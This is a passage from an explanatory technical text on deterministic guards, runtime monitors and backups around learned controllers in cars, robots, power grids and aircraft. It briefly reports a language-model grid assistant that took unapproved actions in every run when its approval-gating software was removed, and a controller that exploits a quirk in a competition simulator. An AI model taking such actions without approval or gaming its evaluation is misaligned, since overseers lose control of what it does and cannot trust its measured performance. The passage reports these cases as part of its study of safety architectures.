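The torque limits have to give the driver time to take over and be low enough for the driver to overpower the steering. In 2018 comma required that, after a completely wrong steering command, the driver should have at least one second before the car strayed significantly from its path. *Safety* now gives a figure that comma derives from two ISO standards for driver assistance: maximum steering moves the car one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds, which corresponds to a constant sideways acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 85 centimetres on each side, so the driver has to respond before the 0.9 seconds are up. That may be enough time for somebody who is watching the road with both hands on the wheel, but it is very little for somebody looking at a phone.

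In 2018, comma required that a driver be able to correct openpilot with less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque at the steering wheel. On a wheel with a 19-centimetre radius, 3 newton-metres is a push of about 16 newtons at the rim, roughly the force needed to hold up 1.6 kilograms.

comma also required a second of reaction time if the steering torque suddenly disappeared in a bend. This qualifies its own statement that in a driver-assistance system, doing nothing is always safe. Doing nothing in a bend is safe only because somebody is there to turn the wheel.

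#### Limits that change with speed

Some cars accept a steering angle or a path curvature instead of a torque. A fixed cap works badly for these commands because sideways acceleration equals speed squared times curvature. openpilot's tests for Ford cars allow a curvature of up to 0.02 per metre, which is a circle with a 50-metre radius. At 5 metres per second, this curvature produces a gentle sideways acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared. At 25 metres per second, it would require 12.5 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can provide.

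The Ford code therefore adds limits for higher speeds. Above 10 metres per second, the commanded curvature must stay within 0.002 per metre of the car's actual curvature. At 25 metres per second, this means a command can increase lateral acceleration by at most 1.25 metres per second squared. The maximum rate at which the commanded curvature can increase also halves between 5 and 25 metres per second. These rules fail if the speed reading is wrong, so the panda compares two speed signals and withdraws permission when they differ by more than 2 metres per second.

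When comma added support for Tesla cars in 2025, it redesigned the angle limits around the sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) that a passenger feels. According to *openpilot 0.9.9*, the same maximum values now apply at all speeds on these cars. An acceleration limit of 3 metres per second squared, for example, gives a minimum turning radius of 33 metres at 10 metres per second and 300 metres at 30. The guard is slightly more complicated because it has to calculate the angle limit from the speed, but it no longer has to restrict steering as tightly at low speeds to be safe at high ones.

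The limits are 2 metres per second squared for acceleration and 3.5 for braking. The braking limit protects people behind the car from a sudden, needless stop, but it means openpilot needs 129 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, compared with 56 metres for a car braking hard at 8 metres per second squared. Emergency braking therefore has to come from the driver or the car's original system, and the Ford tests check that the panda never lets through a message that would disable that system.

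#### How much the code can show

The panda's code is short enough to check in ways that nobody can apply to the network. According to *opendbc*, the repository that holds it, the device sends nothing by default, automatic checks compare the code with a coding standard for safety-critical C, and each supported type of car has its own unit tests. The tests must run every line of the safety code. comma also plants violations of the coding standard to test its checker. Anyone who publishes a modified version of the safety code must keep the whole test suite passing, and comma bans users of non-compliant versions from its servers.

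These tests can show that the panda enforces a limit of 384, but not that a command of 200 is sensible. With torque well inside the limits, a car can drift sideways at half a metre per second and cross a lane line in under two seconds. comma's *Limitations* page warns of unexpected steering and says that openpilot may not steer around stopped vehicles, pedestrians or construction barriers. The fixed limits slow down the consequences of a mistake, and the driver has to notice and correct it. Designers of driverless cars can't rely on a driver to do this, so they need rules about distances to other road users instead.

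### The UN's limits on automatic steering

UN Regulation No. 79, which governs steering equipment in Europe and many other countries, sets similar limits on systems that keep a vehicle in its lane. The system may produce sideways acceleration of at most 3 metres per second squared in a passenger car and 2.5 in a heavy vehicle. Jerk, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 metres per second cubed. The driver must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force.

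If a system malfunctioned under these limits and raised its sideways acceleration at the full permitted jerk up to 3 metres per second squared, the car would move one metre sideways in about 1.1 seconds, close to the 0.9 seconds under comma's limits. The force limit is looser than comma's, since 50 newtons on the same wheel, with its 19-centimetre radius, is 9.5 newton-metres, three times the torque in comma's 2018 requirement. Most adults can easily apply that much torque if they are holding the wheel.

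Regulators use such limits to keep malfunctions controllable, but the limits apply equally to good decisions, such as a swerve around a child that might need 6 metres per second squared. Tesla's *Article 39* page, about its application for an exemption from European rules, lists a request that its FSD (Supervised) system may exceed the specified sideways accelerations. Another request would let the system begin manoeuvres even when it has detected that the driver is inattentive. A higher acceleration limit gives the driver less time to correct a mistake, which is a greater problem when the driver is inattentive and needs longer to respond.

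### Stopping and slowing a robot

A person near an industrial robot usually can't steer it as a driver steers a car, and may be looking away, so robot safety standards rely less on human correction. They require safety functions in a dedicated safety controller and in the motor drives, with two channels that check each other so that one fault doesn't remove the protection.

The most basic safety function in a motor drive is *safe torque off*. A drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off in a precise sequence, and safe torque off blocks the switching signals. The motor stays connected to the supply but can't produce sustained torque. Even if two transistors fail in the worst combination, a typical permanent-magnet motor can only jump to a new position and stay there. With four pole pairs, the jump is at most 45 degrees. Behind a 100:1 gearbox, this moves the joint by 0.45 degrees,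 or the end of a one-metre arm by about 8 millimetres.

The function doesn't brake the motor, so a fast-moving arm would coast. Safety controllers therefore often command a controlled stop first, then remove the torque once the arm is at rest or a time limit has passed. Robots that would fall without power need a different method.

*Safely limited speed* lets the robot run but stops it if it exceeds a set speed. When a technician guides an industrial robot with a hand-held control inside its fence, the usual maximum is 250 millimetres per second. For an arm turning about its base with its tool one metre away, this is only 14 degrees per second. The safety controller uses its own code to compute the speed from joint sensors, regardless of the learned policy's commands. As with openpilot, it makes sense for ordinary software to clip those commands slightly below the limit, because every violation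 stops the robot.

*Speed and separation monitoring* lets the robot move quickly when people are far away. The required distance is roughly

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowance for measurement errors

The standards assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second unless sensors measure the person's speed. Suppose the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres. With an allowance of 20 centimetres, the required separation is 1.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2, or about 1.1 metres. If the robot moves at 2 metres per second and brakes equally hard, it needs 2.1 metres. The rule requires a sensor that reliably detects people, and factories have mostly used safety-rated laser scanners for this.

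### How hard a robot may touch a person

With *power and force limiting*, designers accept that the robot will touch people but keep the contact mild. ISO published contact limits in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Its pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person began to feel pain. The limits are meant to keep contact near the onset of pain, well below serious injury.

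The specification sets separate force limits for clamping, where the robot traps a body part against something, and for brief impacts, where the body part can move away. For most body regions, the impact limit is twice the clamping limit. There is no impact limit for the face or skull, because designers should prevent contact with the head wherever they reasonably can.

| Body region | Clamping limit | Impact limit | Effective mass | Stiffness |
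|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | none given | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 40 kg | 25 N/mm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 40 kg | 10 N/mm |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 75 kg | 50 N/mm |

A robot's control software can limit speed more easily than impact force, so engineers convert one into the other. The specification treats the body part as a mass behind a spring. Compressing a spring of stiffness k until it pushes back with force F takes an energy of F² ÷ 2k. The energy available in a collision is ½μv², where v is the relative speed and μ combines the two masses:

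μ = 1 ÷ (1/body mass + 1/robot mass)

Setting the energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F ÷ √(μk)

The specification defines the robot's effective mass as half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the whole load. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram tool therefore has an effective mass of 15 kilograms. If it hits somebody's chest, the reduced mass μ is 1 ÷ (1/40 + 1/15), or 10.9 kilograms. The permitted energy is 280² ÷ 50,000, about 1.6 joules, which is as much as a one-kilogram bag gains by falling 16 centimetres. The speed limit is 280 ÷ √(10.9 × 25,000), or 0.54 metres per second.

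For a hand, the same robot could move at 1.35 metres per second, because a hand is light and moves out of the way. A chest against a wall can't move away, so the clamping limit of 140 newtons applies. Using the robot's full 15 kilograms in place of μ then gives a speed of only 0.23 metres per second. This calculation ignores the motors, which may keep pushing after contact, so the robot also needs a force limit that stops them.

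#### When the robot chooses what to hold

The calculation works well for an arm that carries the same part all day, but two of its inputs can be wrong for an AI-driven robot that picks up whatever it's asked to. One is the mass. *Physical AI* points out that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass uncertain. If the load in the example weighed 15 kilograms instead of 5, an impact with the chest at 0.54 metres per second would produce about 330 newtons, nearly a fifth over the limit.

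The permitted force and speed also depend on the contact area, because the specification limits pressure to 240 newtons per square centimetre for a brief impact on the breastbone. At 280 newtons, this requires a contact area of at least 1.2 square centimetres, which a rounded plastic cover provides. The tip of a screwdriver might have an area of 0.1 square centimetres, which reduces the permitted force to 24 newtons and the permitted speed to less than 5 centimetres per second. A robot with correct, verified limits for an empty gripper would therefore be far outside the specification after picking up the screwdriver. Somebody has to restrict what the robot may hold, set the limits for the most dangerous object it could pick up, or find a reliable way to recognize dangerous objects.

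The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, reflects this dependence on the task. It refers to collaborative applications instead of "collaborative robots", since an arm that is acceptable with a foam pad may be unacceptable with a blade. It also incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, including the contact limits that were previously only in that separate specification.

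Other changes affect the safety controller. The 2011 edition generally required one level of reliability for safety functions, equivalent to between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million. The new edition sets requirements for each function and divides robots into two classes, with lighter requirements for small machines that can do little harm. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, because an intruder could defeat a speed limit by changing it, without damaging any hardware.

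### How robot makers describe the split

Companies that build AI-driven robots and their computers describe a division much like openpilot's, though they often put the two parts closer together. NVIDIA says its robot computer, IGX Thor, contains a "safety island" with its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs, physically isolated from the processors that run the AI. According to the company, the island can support functions up to SIL 3, the second-strictest safety integrity level. The software can also run two separate virtual machines, one with Linux for AI and one with QNX, an operating system common in certified safety equipment, for safety-critical functions.

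These statements cover only the platform. Engineers could build a SIL 3 function on the safety island, but whether a robot's speed limit or emergency stop meets SIL 3 also depends on the sensors, motor drives and brakes. NVIDIA offers a communication protocol for sensor data that it rates at SIL 2, but says its robotics middleware is not yet available for safety applications. Its detailed note on using the system for safety is available only under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't examine it as they can the panda's code.

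NVIDIA also argues for including some learned perception in the protection itself. It says traditional safety, built for structured environments, no longer works as robots move out of safety cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". Its proposed system uses cameras around a building and AI perception to adjust robots' behavior when people are near. NVIDIA says that Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is using NVIDIA's computer and software in its own system for detecting people.

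That would use a neural network for the part of separation monitoring that factories have done with laser scanners. The distance formula and the stop command would still be deterministic, but the guard would apply them only when the network detected a person. Google DeepMind says that its models' ability to stop for people is not safety-rated. NVIDIA wants to build a safety-rated system with much of the same technology, and isolated hardware meets only part of that requirement. It can protect the safety software from a crash in the AI software, but if the network misses a person crouching behind a pallet, the isolated processor will calculate the speed as if the room were empty.

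## Electrical limits in power grids and industrial plants

Unlike stopping a robot arm, which usually leaves the machines around it unaffected, disconnecting a power line shifts its current to other lines almost at once and may push them past their limits. Grid engineers therefore have to decide which device acts first, how long the others wait, and when a device must stay connected under stress. They arrange protection in layers that act at very different speeds.

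| Layer | What it acts on | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Protection inside an inverter | Transistor current, internal voltage | Microseconds to milliseconds |
| Protective relays | Current, voltage or frequency | 0.05 seconds to a few seconds |
| Automatic load shedding | Frequency | Tenths of a second after a threshold |
| Reserve power stations | Frequency | Seconds to minutes |
| Operators | Line loadings, forecasts, reserves | Minutes to hours |

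Most learned controllers for grids make a decision every few minutes, so the fast layers usually act before the controller gets its next measurements.

### How relays coordinate

A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency, and opens a circuit breaker if the reading stays beyond a threshold. On high-voltage lines, the relay and breaker together usually clear a short circuit in about a tenth of a second. On local networks, engineers often use longer delays so that the relay nearest the fault acts first.

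A common type of overcurrent relay has two settings. The *pickup current* is the level above which the relay starts timing, and the time setting scales the delay. The international standard IEC 60255 defines several delay curves, including this one:

delay in seconds = time setting × 0.14 ÷ ((current ÷ pickup)^0.02 − 1)

Suppose a cable runs from a substation to an industrial estate and then on to a village. Relay A is at the substation and relay B is at the estate, where the village's section begins. The village draws up to 200 amperes, so engineers set B's pickup at 250 amperes. The current at relay A also supplies the estate, so A's pickup is 500 amperes.

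A short circuit in the village sends 2,500 amperes through both relays. That is ten times B's pickup, and with a time setting of 0.1, B trips after 0.30 seconds. The same current is only five times A's pickup, and with a time setting of 0.15, A would trip after 0.64 seconds. The difference gives B's breaker time to open, so the village loses power and the estate keeps it. If B's breaker jams, A clears the fault about a third of a second later than B would have, but the estate loses power too. If the fault is between the substation and the estate, no fault current passes through B, and at 5,000 amperes A trips after 0.45 seconds.

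The relay responds to current, whatever the cause. If a controller reroutes power so that B carries 300 amperes, the relay trips B after about four seconds, even though nothing is broken. Factories have a similar problem with large motors, which can draw six times their normal current for several seconds while starting. A motor's relay must trip slowly enough to let the motor start, but fast enough to protect it if the rotor jams.

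### Inverters and the duty to stay connected

Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, which use fast-switching transistors to produce alternating current. A conventional generator can briefly deliver several times its rated current into a short circuit. An inverter's transistors would overheat at that current, so its control software typically caps the current at 1.1 to 1.5 times the rated value, and a faster hardware circuit switches the transistors off if the cap fails.

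The current cap protects the inverter but can leave a relay with too little current to trip it. If the main supply fails, for example, a battery at the estate might feed the village through relay B. At 11,000 volts, a 3.5-megavolt-ampere inverter has a rated current of about 184 amperes. If its output is capped at 1.2 times that, it can deliver only 220 amperes into a short circuit. Relay B would not trip because its pickup is 250 amperes, so the engineers would need a different setting or a relay that also responds to low voltage.

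Inverters also disconnect if the voltage or frequency at their terminals leaves a permitted band. When inverters supplied little of the grid's power, rules favoured quick disconnection, partly to protect repair crews from lines that a solar panel was still feeding. But a short circuit on a major line can lower the voltage across a whole region until a relay clears the fault. Thousands of inverters may disconnect in response, as has happened, and the grid then loses generation when it is already disturbed.

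Grid rules therefore require *ride-through*, which means staying connected for a set time during a disturbance. The 2018 edition of IEEE 1547, the US standard for generators on local networks, has these requirements for low voltage in its strictest category:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum duty |
|---|---|
| 70% to 88% | Keep supplying current for 20 seconds |
| 50% to 70% | Keep supplying current for 10 seconds |
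| Below 50% | Pause the current, but stay ready to resume, for 1 second |

By default, the inverter must then trip after 21 seconds below 88% of nominal voltage, or after 2 seconds below 50%. The guard therefore has both an earliest and a latest permitted time to trip. These times must be coordinated with the relays' clearing times. In the cable example, relay A takes 0.64 seconds to clear a fault if B's breaker jams, so an inverter that tripped after half a second would disconnect before the fault was cleared.

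Staying connected during a voltage dip puts stress on the equipment. Power is voltage times current, so at 20% of normal voltage, an inverter limited to 1.2 times its rated current can deliver only 24% of its rated power. A 3-megawatt wind turbine at full output would then deliver 0.72 megawatts while the wind still supplied 3 megawatts. Over 0.15 seconds, the surplus would be about 340 kilojoules, which would have to heat a braking resistor or speed up the rotor. The resistor can absorb only so much before the turbine has to trip to avoid damage. Turbine owners would prefer tight trip limits because they pay for burnt-out converters, but grid operators have to replace the lost power and want looser limits.

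### Load shedding, reserves and operators

If a large power station fails, the frequency falls because the remaining generators slow down as they supply the missing power from their own rotation. Ignoring any help from reserves, the initial rate is roughly

fall in hertz per second = normal frequency × share of power lost ÷ (2 × inertia constant)

The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply their full rated output. With a constant of 4 seconds, a 50-hertz grid that loses 10% of its power falls by about 0.6 hertz per second and reaches 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds. If inverters have replaced half the rotating machines and contribute no inertia, the grid reaches 49 hertz in 0.8 seconds.

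Relays in continental Europe start disconnecting customers when the grid frequency falls to 49 hertz. They disconnect more in steps as the frequency falls further, up to nearly half of all demand by 48 hertz. No operator could choose whom to disconnect quickly enough, so engineers decide in advance.

Reserves normally stop the fall before this happens. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes power stations that run continuously at partial output so that they can respond immediately. Dalrymple, who directs a British government research programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at over £3 billion a year. Operators lack a detailed picture of how close they are to a blackout, so they keep wide margins and waste some renewable energy. AI is appealing largely because it might let them narrow those margins safely.

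A moderately overloaded line takes minutes to heat up and sag, so operators have time to change the output of power stations, curtail wind and solar power, charge or discharge batteries, or switch lines.

### Where learned controllers work today

In control rooms, AI mostly gives advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI decision-support tools deployed in a grid control room. The tool recommends corrective actions, and the operators keep full control.

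*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a prototype assistant tested on a computer model of the Greek transmission network. The language model can only choose among approved analysis tools and fill in their inputs. Separate software blocks all other tools, limits the number of steps, and holds any action with side effects until an operator approves it. It copies the numbers in each answer directly from the calculations, so the model can't invent them. These rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models. Without this software, one of the models carried out unapproved actions in all 45 runs that called for approval. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with nearly two seconds for the language model.

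The rules didn't ensure correct answers. In the main test of 590 runs, the assistant completed 93.7% of its tasks. Some of its mistakes involved giving a real figure from the wrong source, such as a solar forecast in reply to a question about wind. The assistant labels its sources, so an operator who reads the label can catch such a mistake.

Researchers have trained controllers to regulate voltage on local networks with batteries, inverters and capacitors (which can raise local voltage). In *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated training tasks, twelve devices share a reward for reducing energy losses. The simulator scores voltage violations, overheating and device violations separately, but no guard blocks the actions that cause them.

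*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) describes a controller for power-electronic links between local lines. It enforces device limits deterministically but provides only probabilistic guarantees for network limits. A fixed calculation inside the controller adjusts every command to fit the capacity of the links. For the network's voltage limits, a trained classifier predicts whether each command is safe, and a second learned controller replaces any command predicted to be unsafe.

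In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) use a physical calculation for the network limits too, at least during training. Before each command takes effect, a trial calculation predicts the voltages. If any voltage would leave the permitted band, typically within 5% of nominal, a module that imitates an operator switches a capacitor or adjusts a battery. The learned controller trains on the corrected commands. On a simulated 13-node network, it had less severe voltage violations and lower losses than the comparison methods.

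For whole transmission grids, researchers mostly use Grid2Op, a simulator that the French grid operator RTE developed. Its controllers can switch lines, regroup connections inside substations and change generator output. Switching costs much less than paying power stations to change their output. Xie's *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems* finds that the evidence for AI in power systems generally still comes largely from offline accuracy tests and a limited range of simulations.

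### Checking an action with a power-flow calculation

A *power-flow calculation* computes the voltage at each node and the flow on each line from the power that each generator supplies and each customer draws. A guard can run it on a proposed action and reject the action if a line would exceed its limit.

Suppose three identical lines carry 180 megawatts between two regions, 60 each, and each can carry 100. A controller proposes to open one of them. The remaining two would then carry 90 megawatts each, so a check that only compares these loads with the line limits would accept the action. But if one of those two lines then failed, the last would carry 180. Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any single line or generator, a rule known as N-1, and a check that included this rule would reject the action.

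The guard also needs a fallback for when it rejects an action. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a shield that vetoes any action that would load a line above 98% and does nothing instead. In tests that began with a forced line outage, a learned controller lasted about 50 of 200 steps by itself and 158 with the veto. The average peak load was still 114% with the veto, perhaps because doing nothing doesn't relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. The paper contains unfinished drafting notes and describes the fallback inconsistently, so its numbers are weak evidence.

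Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, provide better evidence on checked actions, although their final controller contains no learned parts. They entered a competition in which the controller has to keep a simulated grid with 186 lines running for a week despite random outages. Like a relay, the simulator disconnects a line that stays overloaded for more than three five-minute steps, or immediately if the load exceeds twice the limit.

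Their controller generates many candidate actions and simulates most of them ten minutes ahead with a full power-flow calculation. One source of candidates is an existing optimiser that uses a simplified model of the grid. They compared several versions on the same 764 scenarios:

| Controller | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|
| Optimiser alone, without simulated checks | 70 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |
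| Full controller without the optimiser | 631 |
| Full controller | 706 |

The optimiser by itself did worse than doing nothing, mostly because it led to requests that generators couldn't meet. But its suggestions helped when the controller simulated them first and discarded the bad ones. The full controller also has other sources of actions and prepares for planned outages, so checking alone doesn't account for the increase from 70 to 706. A longer check, which simulates 40 minutes ahead when lines are already overloaded, added 18 completed scenarios.

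One part of the controller exploits a quirk of the competition. The simulator cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines it could attack there is already out of service, whereas a real attacker could choose another line. The controller therefore keeps one of those lines open in each region. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues stopped it from opening those lines, the number of attacks rose from 62 to 2,378, and the controller completed 679 scenarios.

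Earlier versions also included learned components. A network that suggested extra actions made no detectable difference, and one that ranked actions did only as well as the hand-written formula. A learned controller that chose actions without simulating them did worse after training than before.

### What the check costs

Simulation was fast enough for that competition. The controller made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds and took 10.2 seconds at most, with five minutes available. It completed 189 of the 208 scenarios in the final test.

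In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) replaced simulation with a network trained to predict the load on the worst-affected line after each action. On a test grid with 36 substations and 66,978 possible actions, choosing an action by exhaustive simulation took 184 milliseconds. Using the learned estimate took 0.9 milliseconds and earned 94.6% of the reward, while a standard learned controller that used neither earned 76%.

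An operator who decides every five minutes has little reason to give up 5% of the reward to save 184 milliseconds. The saving matters more in training, where ten million decisions would take 21 days at the slower speed and less than three hours at the faster one. The estimate can be wrong, like any other learned output, so it would be sensible to use it to shortlist actions and then run the real calculation on the final choice.

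Planning further ahead also helps, though the choice of reward can matter more. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) measured how much of a four-week period each controller survived on a small grid with 14 substations. A basic learned controller that switched lines survived 40.3% of the period, and the best one without look-ahead search survived 91.8%. A controller that simulated up to 250 possible continuations before acting reached 98.4% when rewarded for survival alone, but only 92.8% with its original reward, so most of its lead came from the change in reward. The search controller also needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for the best controller without search.

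A power-flow check can't catch problems that its calculation leaves out. Krame Kadurha and colleagues, for example, do not simulate unannounced outages. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes a tool that suggests switching actions to operators. The tool skips short-circuit and stability calculations because they would take too long, and leaves any such studies to the operators. In Belgium, operators try to find a switching solution within 30 minutes, so the tool has to finish early enough for them to review its suggestions. Switching lines changes the short-circuit current, so a plan could keep every line below 100% loading and still leave a relay unable to detect a fault.

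### Google's cooling controller

Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known early case of a learned system directly controlling an industrial plant. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment, and managers decided whether to follow them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% of the cooling energy. The operators found the recommendations too much work to carry out and asked whether the system could act by itself.

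*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and chose the most efficient action that satisfied the operators' constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked the command against a second set of constraints before carrying it out.

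If the AI violated a constraint, the equipment switched automatically and gradually to a neutral state. Operators could also end AI control at any time and return to the existing rules. Falling back is easier here than it usually is in a grid, because the building had already run on those rules and cooling conditions generally change slowly enough for a handover.

Direct control saved 12% at launch and about 30% after nine months, as the system gathered more data. Gamble and Gao say the team deliberately restricted it to a narrower operating range, giving up some savings. Comparing the 30% with the advisory system's 40% doesn't reliably show how much the restriction reduced savings, since the two figures may come from different sites and baselines.

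Learned controllers have since run other plants. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the cooling-equipment company Trane reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials at two commercial sites. The automation company Yokogawa reported that its learned controller ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days in early 2022, and the plant adopted it for regular use in 2023. Transmission operators have been slower to adopt AI. In 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* described even AI advice in their control rooms as in its infancy.

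## The case for limits computed while the system runs

A fixed limit has to be safe in the worst situation a machine will meet, so it is stricter than necessary in most others. Suppose a delivery vehicle can brake at 5 metres per second squared and sometimes works with obstacles only 10 metres ahead. The highest speed from which it can stop in 10 metres is 10 metres per second, so a fixed speed cap can't be higher than that. With 90 metres of clear road, the vehicle could safely travel at 30 metres per second. A guard that measures the distance and recalculates the stopping distance many times a second can allow the higher speed on the clear road and the lower one near obstacles.

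Many control theorists prefer this kind of guard. It uses a model of the machine's motion to compute the last moment when intervening would still work, and it doesn't interfere with the learned controller before then. Hobbs and colleagues see it as a way to avoid the usual trade-off between safety and performance, since one component can be designed for performance and the other only for safety. One of their examples is the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders upload programs over the internet to drive small wheeled robots. The staff couldn't realistically check every program in advance, so a guard alters the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions, whichever program is running.

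### Simplex: a trusted backup behind an untrusted controller

Many of these guards follow the Simplex architecture, which began as a way to update industrial software without stopping the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had improved a process on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the change because the last change to the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Extra computers don't solve this problem if they all run the same program and vote on the output. Even a good update has no effect if only a minority of them receive it, and a faulty update to the majority makes the whole system fail.

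Sha and colleagues therefore wanted redundant controllers that could differ as long as each met the same safety requirements. They compare this to an airliner's oxygen masks, which work differently from the pressurised cabin but also keep passengers alive. They also divide a machine's possible states into operational, mishap (involving damage or injury) and hazardous, which lies between the other two. The safety margin is the distance from the operational states to the nearest mishap state, and a backup has to act within that margin.

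Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they have proved correct. The fast program runs first, but it can access the list only through a small verified component that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. When the fast program finishes, the component checks the order in one pass. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes longer than promised, bubble sort sorts it instead. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

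The scheme works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need almost 500,000.

A guard for a machine usually can't check commands in this way, because nobody can say whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha's guard instead checks whether the command would leave the machine within its stability margin, where a trusted backup controller could still take over. If a command might take the machine outside that margin, the guard rejects it and switches to the backup. Otherwise it accepts the complex controller's command.

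Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one was written for that aircraft. The second, simpler one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which airlines had flown for over 25 years. The normal controller performs better over a wide range of conditions, but while it is flying the 777, the aircraft should stay within the range in which the simpler controller can keep it stable.

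According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup or the switch, that the backup runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. The first requirement resembles the isolation that Wassyng and colleagues seek with separate hardware. But a Simplex backup normally uses the same motors as the controller it replaces, and often the same sensors, so the isolation is less complete.

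### Which states are safe

The switching rule must specify exactly when the backup can still keep the machine safe. A safe set is a set of states, all within the machine's safety limits, from which the guard can keep the machine in the set indefinitely using commands the machine can carry out. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the largest safe set contains every combination of distance d and speed v for which d ≥ v²/(2a), where a is the car's maximum braking deceleration.

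The safe set of a Simplex guard also depends on its backup. Hobbs and colleagues consider a vehicle that moves at constant speed near a straight boundary and whose only backup is a continuous turn in one direction. Suppose it turns left with a radius of one kilometre. If the vehicle is heading straight for the boundary, the backup needs one kilometre of room. If the vehicle is travelling parallel to the boundary with the boundary on its left, the backup needs two kilometres, because the turn first takes the vehicle towards the boundary. With the boundary on its right, it needs none. A second backup that turned right would make the left-hand case safe at any distance, and the guard could let the learned controller run for longer before intervening.

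Engineers can calculate a safe set in advance and store it as a formula, or they can have the guard test states as they come up. To test a state, the guard simulates accepting the proposed command and then starting the backup. It accepts the command only if the simulated machine stays within every limit and ends in a condition already known to be safe, such as a standstill or a holding circle. A formula is quick to evaluate but hard to find for a complicated machine, and it often excludes many safe states. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but its predictions generally become less accurate further into the future.

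### Auto GCAS in service

The F-16's Auto GCAS repeatedly simulates the path the aircraft would follow during a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with stored terrain data. The system starts the recovery when the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, and ends it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

Many of the requirements bar the system from starting a recovery during a landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem the system relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or turn the system off. They can also choose smaller buffers for low flying, which reduces protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots liked the manoeuvre partly because it matched their own training.

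The system entered service in autumn 2014, and less than two years later it saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, had twice radioed an order to recover and was shouting it a third time when the system took over. One rescue can't establish a success rate, but it is better evidence than a simulation because the system had to work with a real aircraft, real sensors and an unplanned dive.

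Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98%, which increased test pilots' trust in the system, but they don't explain what the figure measures. If it meant that the system failed in one dangerous dive out of fifty, the system would reach only SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. That would be inadequate for many chemical plants but still very valuable to a pilot who has passed out.

One recovery manoeuvre is enough for the F-16 because the ground is always below it. A related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres, and experimental ground-collision systems for small drones and cargo aircraft may consider three or more. Such systems commonly wait until only one manoeuvre would still work, then carry it out just before it's too late.

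### Using a backup that nobody has verified

In the original Simplex design, engineers must prove beforehand that the backup controller is safe, which is difficult for many machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. The backup can be a neural network and can sometimes be wrong, because the guard checks each of its plans before relying on it.

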